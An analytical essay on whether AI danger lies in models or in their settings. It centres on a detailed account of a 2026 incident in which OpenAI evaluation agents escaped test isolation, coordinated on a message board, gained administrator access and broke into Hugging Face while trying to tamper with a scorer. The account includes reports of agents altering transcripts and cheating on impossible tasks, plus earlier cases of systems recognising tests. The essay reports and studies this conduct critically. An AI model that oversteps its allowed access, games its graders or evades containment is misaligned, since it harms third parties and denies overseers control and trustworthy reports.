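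A system's behaviour in testing can be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Korzekwa's best example comes from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment, whose inputs never changed, and to stop reproducing there. In another case, researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

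Korzekwa's other reason is that an advanced system could do harm while its developers were still building or testing it. It might copy itself over the internet, manipulate a staff member or exploit a hardware weakness. He notes that spreading between computers does not take much intelligence. In 1988 a worm with no ability to plan, released from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day.

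His point about testing partly supports the sociotechnical side, since it amounts to the claim that findings from one setting may not hold in another. His point about escape requires the extra assumption that advanced systems will seek influence outside the task they were given. In early 2023 he could support this with theoretical work and with examples such as a game-playing program that found and used a glitch to raise its score. The evidence has changed since then, most visibly in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The next section covers that incident.

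Two other routes to harm do not need this assumption. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and employees could misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes both routes. It also warns of misaligned agents, and treats training as the hardest step to reverse. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by withdrawing the model, but somebody can still steal the weights even if the company never runs it again. METR compares AI development to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require security long before anyone uses the results.

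METR still considers testing before release necessary. Its staff also want companies to test earlier, at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Most of these cases, though, are not strictly dangers before deployment, because employees who use a model for their work have already deployed it, even if the public has never seen it. The harder case is a model that nobody is using yet. There the danger comes from training itself or from theft, and a stolen model causes harm only if the thief uses it.

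### Upstream and downstream

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish between two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. Upstream safety is the work frontier developers do on a model's general capabilities, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. All three authors work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, so they come from the downstream side.

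They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and check its control software especially carefully. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone approaches it. An engineer who had the robot but didn't know where it would be used would not know which protection to build first.

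The car industry has tried to get around this. One of its standards lets engineers analyse a component separately from any particular use, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three York researchers advised on one such analysis, of a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might put a motor on each wheel, drive only the rear wheels, or choose some other arrangement. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which proved harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so McDermid and colleagues doubt that tests out of context can be enough.

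McDermid and colleagues also find that the dangers on the upstream list don't match the usual downstream categories. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, sets warning thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the ability to speed up AI research. These are not hazards in the downstream sense, because it is not yet clear who would be harmed or how. McDermid and colleagues suggest comparing them to what aviation engineers call particular risks, which are single failures with far-reaching consequences. The standard example is an engine that bursts out of its casing and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The comparison is a good one because such an engine is dangerous on any route the aircraft flies. Safety engineers usually judge danger in context, but they also plan for some failures in every context because the consequences are so serious.

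The two traditions also differ widely on what failure rate is acceptable. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Upstream evaluators report that attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that how serious this is depends on what harm the model can do once the trick has worked, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

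McDermid and colleagues would like upstream findings to feed into downstream analysis. Upstream researchers know, for example, that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data. A downstream engineer would turn this into a specific question, such as whether a self-driving car trained in France will misread German road signs. They admit that nobody has yet found a systematic way to do this with general-purpose models.

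### Working back from the harm

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University takes the downstream focus further. It finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling and argues that risk assessment should cover the whole sociotechnical system. Current practice, it says, starts with a hazard, such as a model's capability, and reasons forward to the harm it might cause. The essay recommends that officials instead start with a harm, map the people, organisations and software that contribute to it, and then choose where to act.

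They give Hurricane Katrina as an example. Nearly 1,400 people died, and the government responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and a better levee would not repair those. This is a fair warning against looking at only one component, but it doesn't make the levee a poor place to spend money, since a city below sea level needs one even if its public services are excellent.

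The method works best on a harm that people already understand, such as sexual images made or shared without consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists commitments that the Biden administration obtained from companies to address this harm. AI developers agreed to remove nude images from some training data and to test their models for such output. Payment companies agreed to help cut off businesses that sell the images, and Microsoft agreed to a pilot scheme to remove duplicates of reported images from search results. Model tests would not have suggested most of these measures, which also include a 2025 law requiring websites to take down images when a victim reports them.

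For a catastrophe, officials would have to start from a harm that has never occurred. The proposal includes anticipated harms, and the exercise might still be useful. Someone who worked back from a deliberately caused epidemic would find suppliers of materials, laboratory space and skilled helpers as well as the model, and might find the suppliers easier to act on. If the anticipated harm were an AI agent escaping from its developer, though, working back would soon lead to the developer and the model.

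They recommend that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their specific uses rather than the full range of possible risks. This is reasonable for a hospital but suits catastrophic risk badly, because an assessment limited to uses would miss the danger that someone steals model weights that are stored but not in use. Although they criticise the emphasis on models throughout, they accept that evaluating models is necessary but not sufficient.

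### Risk as a sum over settings

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to handle in a formula. Let m be a model and s a setting, meaning a particular combination of users, tools, rules and safeguards. The risk from the model is then

R(m) = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | m, s) × V(s)

P(s) is the probability that the model ends up in setting s, P(harm | m, s) is the probability that it causes harm there, and V(s) is how severe the harm would be. The Σ means we multiply the three terms for each setting and add up the results. Laboratory evaluators mostly try to learn about P(harm | m, s), while field researchers can learn about all three terms for the settings they visit.

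The table below gives invented numbers for two models, with three equally likely settings and harm of equal severity in each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in setting 1 | 0% of uses | 5% of uses |
| Harm in setting 2 | 1% of uses | 5% of uses |
| Harm in setting 3 | 10% of uses | 5% of uses |
| Average over the three | 3.7% | 5% |
| If a careful operator picks the setting | 0% | 5% |
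| If an attacker picks the setting | 10% | 5% |

Model A is somewhat safer on average, but the averages don't show the main difference between the models. An operator can make A completely safe by choosing the setting, but can't make B any safer that way. An evaluator can test B once in any setting and get the right answer for all of them, whereas an evaluator who tests A in setting 1 will find no harm and learn nothing about setting 3.

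It is therefore fair to call B's danger "a property of the model", but misleading to say the same of A's. The description is fair whenever the probability of harm hardly changes across the settings that the model could realistically reach. The same model can behave like A for one kind of harm and like B for another. For example, its contribution to phishing may depend mostly on the recipients' email filters, while its skill at finding software flaws may matter in almost any setting.

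The bottom rows of the table show why control over the setting matters. A company that keeps A on its own servers can confine it to setting 1. If the company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, other people choose the setting, and A becomes the more dangerous model because some of those people will want to cause the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences outside the model is good when the defenders keep control of enough of the conditions there.

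Severity can also reverse the ranking. Suppose harm in setting 3 is 100 times as bad as harm in the other two, which counts as one unit. A's risk is then (0 + 0.01 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units per use, and B's is (0.05 + 0.05 + 5) ÷ 3, or 1.7. People who work on catastrophic risk worry about this situation, where a single rare setting with very severe harm can outweigh all the others. Field researchers are unlikely to have visited such a setting.

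A model can be dangerous without behaving like B in every possible setting. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, describes software that can return only two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable the model inside it, that system can only classify pictures of food, so B's 5 per cent would fall to zero there. But if a danger had to appear in every conceivable setting to count as a property of the model, no danger would count. Petrol doesn't burn in a sealed tank without air, and we still call it flammable because it burns under the conditions in which people are likely to spill it. The hot dog example also assumes that somebody has already trained the model and put it safely inside the software.

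### The laboratory as a setting

Chen and Metcalf concede that a laboratory is itself a sociotechnical setting. Elsewhere in their brief, they object to the idea that developers' responsibility for a product ends at deployment. Korzekwa and METR want that responsibility to begin earlier, and Chen and Metcalf could agree with them without abandoning the sociotechnical view.

The formula can cover danger before deployment if the laboratory is counted as a setting. For a model still in training, the laboratory is the only setting, so its probability is 1. METR assessed laboratories partly as settings in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the risk that such agents are misaligned. METR examined both the models, by looking at what the agents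 could do and how they behaved, and the setting, by looking at how the companies monitored them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without people's knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

The concession lets a defender of the strong thesis answer an obvious counterexample, a model that did harm before release, by replying that the laboratory was the context. But the same kind of reply is available in every case, because every model is somewhere, and even stored weights sit on a server that someone guards well or badly. No observation could therefore count against the thesis. The thesis also no longer supports the conclusion that made people care about it, that regulators can wait until a system reaches its users.

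A more modest claim, which could still turn out to be false, is that differences between laboratories in what they let their models do and how closely they watch them affect the danger as much as differences between the models do. METR's pilot can't test this claim, because each company ran its own models under its own rules, so a difference between two companies could come from the models or the rules. To separate the two, outside evaluators would need to study the same model working under several companies' permissions and monitoring, in a comparison like the one at the Durham coal faces. An open-weight model would be a practical place to start, since no company would have to share its secrets with a competitor.

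## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents running those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Both communities could point to earlier warnings. Korzekwa and METR had warned that a model could do harm while its developers were still testing it, and sociotechnical researchers that tests of a model miss what the people around it do.

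Most of the public facts come from two documents dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes what the agents did and how the company's staff responded. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their agreed remit excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

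### From May to the breach

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which had no direct access to the internet and got the software they needed from a shared service inside the company.

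Agents began to misuse this service in May, during training. Some could not complete their tasks because OpenAI had unintentionally put the files they needed out of reach. One agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet when they should not have. OpenAI did not shut anything down in response, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

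Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

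On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert worked and the staff understood much of what it meant, but the decision that followed was wrong, and no test of the software could have examined that decision.

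The agents continued until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator powers over the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told the software's developer about the flaw. But the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant, although the staff on call had known about the board eight days earlier. The Durham miners had similar trouble at their handovers. The cyber tests restarted on 7 July.

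After OpenAI closed the security hole, it set the same kind of agents to work on the same kind of tasks. By the end of 8 July, they had reached the internet by another route and set up a new board. In an ordinary break-in, by contrast, a company expects the intruder to be outside once it has closed the hole.

### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

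A model often can't tell a defender from an attacker, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise and that Hugging Face's defenders faced. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the defenders found an American company's AI too restricted to help them and turned to a Chinese alternative. The attacking agents, meanwhile, ran with reduced restrictions.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, about agents inside the company's own network. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and made its first public statement on 21 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the family of research models, but staff found another copy still running on 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues count 64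 days from the internal team's observation in May to the shutdown of that last copy.

### The new rules

OpenAI has since isolated its research network more thoroughly from the outside. It is also extending its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, to training and testing, after previously using them mainly on its own staff's coding agents. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also specifying who may stop an experiment and who may approve a restart.

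The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes for the organisation. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but the company was testing its own remedy with hindsight. A different alert reached staff two weeks before the breach and was not enough to prevent it.

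### What the agents were after

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

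The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked. By METR's account, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer for any task. But they reasoned as if the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. That search led hundreds of agents to attack Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never built such a check.

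METR's version deserves more weight on this point, because its investigators mainly set out to study the agents' reasoning and had about 1,300 full transcripts of it, though they warn that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. The difference matters because learning to deceive a scorer weakens a method that developers use to check many other things, while stealing an answer defeats only one test.

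The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their records. METR estimates that agents had made small alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before both came out. Field researchers who hope to study AI agents from their logs need to know which account is right.

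### A loss of control before release

Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that experts thought the incident had exposed major gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment. People who worry about misalignment have good reason to count it as evidence for their view. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a rule that applied only on release would not have covered it.

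METR's pilot study of early 2026 had also provided a forecast of sorts, concluding that agents inside four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. Within months, agents at one of those companies were using outside computers without the company's knowledge. An attack of this kind matches two routes to catastrophe listed in California's law: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The incident did not come near the law's threshold for casualties, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

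For most of the period, though, nobody tried to stop the agents, and responders were able to end the evaluation once they decided to. The phrase "loss of control" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that OpenAI tried to stop the agents and failed. OpenAI did fail to keep the agents confined while they ran, as the failed repair of 6 July showed. A company that can still switch its agents off has a less serious problem than one that can't, provided somebody notices in time. The agents also didn't all behave the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, describes one that took no part because it identified the plan as malicious in its reasoning.

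### A company's decisions

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026), of Data & Society, argues that calling the agents "rogue" makes their autonomy seem like the cause of the breach and so obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Companies train agents to persist and let them choose their own methods, a freedom that he and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion". He argues that the companies remain responsible for setting its limits.

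Singh's most useful observation is that each group had a different view of the incident. An evaluation researcher reading a transcript would have seen odd model behaviour, the security system would have detected suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the shared service would have seen an outage. Hugging Face saw an intruder. Each description called for a different response, and nobody put them together. Singh therefore proposes that a safety team review the findings of both researchers and security staff before any restart, with the power to withhold approval and a duty to record its reasons. Such a review on 6 July might have brought out what the staff on call already knew.

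Nguyen and colleagues are more combative. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held responsible in court, and they cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a model property. They see a model's output as simply the result of human processes and decisions. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

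Their timeline contains an error that makes OpenAI's staff look worse. It places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the 27 June alert, but those figures are METR's and cover 8 to 13 July. The staff on call in June still gave mistaken advice, but they saw an earlier and presumably smaller version of the board.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar argument in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its product look powerful. OpenAI's report gives this suspicion some support. It describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also records that agents probed their surroundings increasingly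 often during training and that staff had seen warning signs in May.

These critics are right about who was responsible, but that doesn't settle what caused the breach. When a chemical company's tank leaks, the company is liable, but investigators still have to find out what was in it. With a weak model, the same careless arrangements would have led to failed tests and perhaps an outage. They led to a breach because the agents could find flaws that the software's developer did not know about. Knowing which laboratories have models that can do this helps a regulator decide which to visit first.

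### An ordinary security failure

Many security specialists found the episode easy to explain. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) called it a major security failure with real and much wider implications, which OpenAI had turned into a publicity opportunity. Saxe and Casper, two researchers interviewed by Scientific American, criticised how the test environment was isolated. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have disconnected it from the outside world altogether, but admitted that he did not know the details of the set-up.

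After OpenAI published its report, attention moved from the isolation to the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed signs the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. Both reports support these criticisms. OpenAI had given many test runs the same credentials, and the lessons it lists include long-established principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

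This view is practical because engineers already know many of the remedies and can apply them without a theory of what the agents wanted. But it would also support the July repair, in which the responders treated the agents as an ordinary intruder, fixed the flaw the agents had used and carried on. Unlike most intruders, the agents were restarted the following day, and their skills came from the victim's own training programme. Ordinary security practice also gives little guidance on whether to fix the impossible tasks, which OpenAI itself considers a significant cause of the incident.

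### The model and the setting

In the formula from the previous section, the probability of harm depends on both the model and the setting. After the incident, OpenAI tested the effect of the setting by giving its models the instructions and software that its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. The test resembles the Tavistock researchers' comparison of coal faces and is good evidence for the weak thesis that context always affects harm. However, the figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the company says only that the tendency "can" fall that far.

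There is also rougher evidence that the model mattered. Two models took part in the attack, the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. They are comparable in scale, but the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. The comparison is loose because the two may not have run in equal numbers or on the same tasks.

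The incident also exposes a weakness in the formula. It treats each use of a model separately, but these agents influenced one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. A single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Even if better instructions had cut the number who joined by a factor of 100, 12 agents would have remained, and one was enough to start the board. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would have missed most of this.

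The model and the setting are also hard to separate over time. OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and get onto the internet. Training rewarded agents that succeeded this way, and OpenAI thinks this likely made them readier to build a board during the July tests. If so, the failure to act in May left a hole open and also helped shape the model that later went through another one. An evaluator who received the finished prototype in July could have measured its tendencies but could not have traced them to a decision in May. An observer in the laboratory might have noticed the decision, but without tests would have known little about its effect on the model.

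### Other breaches and the official inquiries

Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents during tests in 2026. These incidents weaken OpenAI's description of its own case as an outlier. They also weaken any explanation that rests only on OpenAI's culture, though several companies may share the same bad habits. Nguyen and colleagues report at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI, disclosed by other companies and outside researchers. California's attorney general alleges at least 80, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026).

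By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states were investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, had also served a subpoena.

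California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already issued a subpoena, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta adopts the corporate reading of the incident, but his case also depends on the other reading, because an attack is foreseeable only if someone could have known what the models were able to do.

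Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier. They say the companies cannot adequately control what they build and want further AI development halted, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

California's suit could also fill the largest gap in the record. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation, under terms that let the company remove non-public information, though METR says the published text notes any important cut. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting. One commenter on LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the access that America's transport safety board gets after a crash. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and its staff to testify. If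 the case gets that far, outsiders may learn why the staff on call on 27 June thought the run could continue.

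## Can there be field evidence about systems that do not exist yet?

Suppose a court does find out why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. The answer will concern a few people, one message board and a prototype that OpenAI has since shut down. Someone who worries about the models of 2030 may wonder what use it is to them. The same doubt applies to field studies in general, and it comes down to an argument in four steps:

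1. The AI systems that might cause a catastrophe are future ones.
2. Field studies can observe only systems that exist.
3. A finding about one system holds for another only if both share whatever caused it.
4. Whatever would make future systems catastrophic, such as an ability to plan against their operators, is missing from present ones.

If all four are true, field studies can't tell us anything about catastrophe.

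### How far the argument holds

It is now less clear that the dangerous systems all lie in the future. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. They defined this as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. But they drew on evidence published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That was not a loss of control in their sense, since OpenAI could still switch the agents off. Still, present systems now look closer to the feared ones than the argument assumes.

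Much of the sociotechnical system that might fail in 2030 already exists, so field researchers can study it now, even though they can't study the future AI models that will be connected to it. For example, they can study how hospitals are staffed, what old software power companies run, and who is usually allowed to stop a laboratory experiment.

The principle about shared causes is correct, and it means that a field study has to find the causes of what it observes if anyone is to use it later. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a good example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The medical-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason was that the tool's predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had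 already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. A prescription was an excellent clue in old records, but on the ward it came too late to be useful.

The figure of two thirds applies to one product, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for the next. But the cause could recur with any model, however capable, if its developers test it on records that give away the answer. A failure rate goes out of date with the system, so a study may remain useful for much longer if it also explains why the system failed.

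The remaining claim is that present systems lack whatever would make future ones catastrophic. Most of the argument depends on this claim, and supporting it requires studying present systems, because it is an empirical claim about them. How much the claim matters also depends on what a finding is about.

### Machines, people and institutions

Field findings about how an AI system behaves can go out of date quickly. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. We would learn almost nothing about a model released today from a careful count of Sydney's outbursts, because developers repair the faults that users notice and replace models within months.

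The causes of an AI system's behaviour can last longer than the behaviour. Developers who keep rewarding undetected cheating, as OpenAI did in training, should expect more of it, and more capable models will presumably be better at finding ways to cheat and hiding them. In this case, the finding that current models cheat would matter more as models become more capable.

Other findings are about how people respond. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, give examples from older technologies. Car makers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. They add that nobody can design a safe laboratory for dangerous pathogens without knowing what mistakes tired and distracted people make. This knowledge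 still applies when a laboratory gets better computers, because its staff will still get tired.

But people also adapt to the particular machine in front of them. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without help fell by 6 per cent within three months of getting AI support. If people lose a skill by relying on help, they will probably rely even more on help that is more reliable, so the direction of this finding should hold for future systems better than its size. I would trust the finding less for a different kind of machine, such as one that misleads on purpose, because doctors who are used to a tool's unintentional mistakes have had no practice with deliberate deception.

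Findings about institutions should remain valid longest as AI changes, because they depend least on the technology. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics since the 2009 swine flu. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations, although a 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. This pattern does not depend on the virus, and it is a good reason to expect governments to be slow to act on warnings about AI, whatever the AI can do.

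Institutions do change, however. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules for stopping a run, so even an accurate study of the June decisions would be a poor guide to its current procedures. A rise in capability could also make a finding about an institution out of date, even if its people have not changed, because institutions need time to act. OpenAI's agents spent about three days inside Hugging Face's servers. If a later model could do the same work in an hour, a review committee that would have caught the July attack might not meet before the damage was done.

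### If the future resembles the present

How much to trust these findings depends on what one assumes about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor assume continuity, and their 2025 essay compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. If AI spreads in the same way, most of its benefits and risks will come from how people use it, and today's field studies are the beginning of a long record of that use.

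Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They argue that a system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it, so a machine that took instructions that literally would never get the chance to seize the world's resources.

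Some researchers call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. This definition of speculative risk is encouraging for field researchers because it implies that there is something to find out.

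The argument about the robot holds only if good behaviour in a minor role predicts good behaviour in a major one, and if somebody acts on bad behaviour when they see it. The first condition is itself a claim about transfer, and OpenAI failed to meet the second in May. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about organisations that choose whether to adopt a product, which may well be more cautious than a laboratory in a hurry to release one. But not adopting OpenAI's agents did not protect Hugging Face.

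*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that slow adoption explains why jobs will change gradually but doesn't hold back attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company. For misuse, they instead expect defenders to adapt as they have before. Automated tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders have made good use of them even though anyone can download them. They acknowledge that attackers briefly had the upper hand when worms first spread across the internet, and that 15-year-olds took down leading websites.

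In November 2026, two writers who have spent much of their careers on climate change and nuclear power wrote in Breakthrough Journal that they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people usually admit. They point out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and they compare the incidents of 2026 to test flights, in which engineers deliberately push a prototype to extremes. They complain that other people have extrapolated from these tests to chaos everywhere.

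This is a fair warning about customers' chatbots, but the comparison with test flights weakens their argument. Engineers fly prototypes to extremes because what they learn carries over to ordinary service. And if a prototype left the test range and damaged someone else's property, that would count as an accident, whatever the purpose of the flight. The qualification about reasonable safeguards also makes their claim hard to refute, because after any incident someone can say the safeguards were not reasonable.

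Some predictions based on continuity can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, claims that both have already failed or soon will. Whether the persuasion prediction has failed is open to argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that getting someone to give a small sum to charity shows much. But if both predictions clearly fail, it will be harder to assume that people's responses to today's systems are a guide to their responses to later ones.

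### If there is a break

The opposite assumption is that sufficiently capable systems will behave strategically, taking into account who is watching and how they would respond to bad behaviour. A system that shared its developers' aims and one that was waiting for a better opportunity to pursue different aims would both behave well in their early jobs, so their records there wouldn't show which was which. The main argument for continuity would then fail, because the step-by-step trials meant to weed out dangerous systems would let through those that were waiting.

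Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and think defenders have several advantages. Developers can look inside a model, AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and other defences would remain if detection failed. These are good reasons to work on the problem, but they don't show that we can take a good field record at face value in the meantime.

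The computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten humanity's survival, but that working on their safety could still help later. A solution to a safety problem in self-driving cars, for instance, might also work for more powerful systems. But they warned that a technique that works on current systems and fails on more capable ones could create "a false sense of security" and so lead to a disaster.

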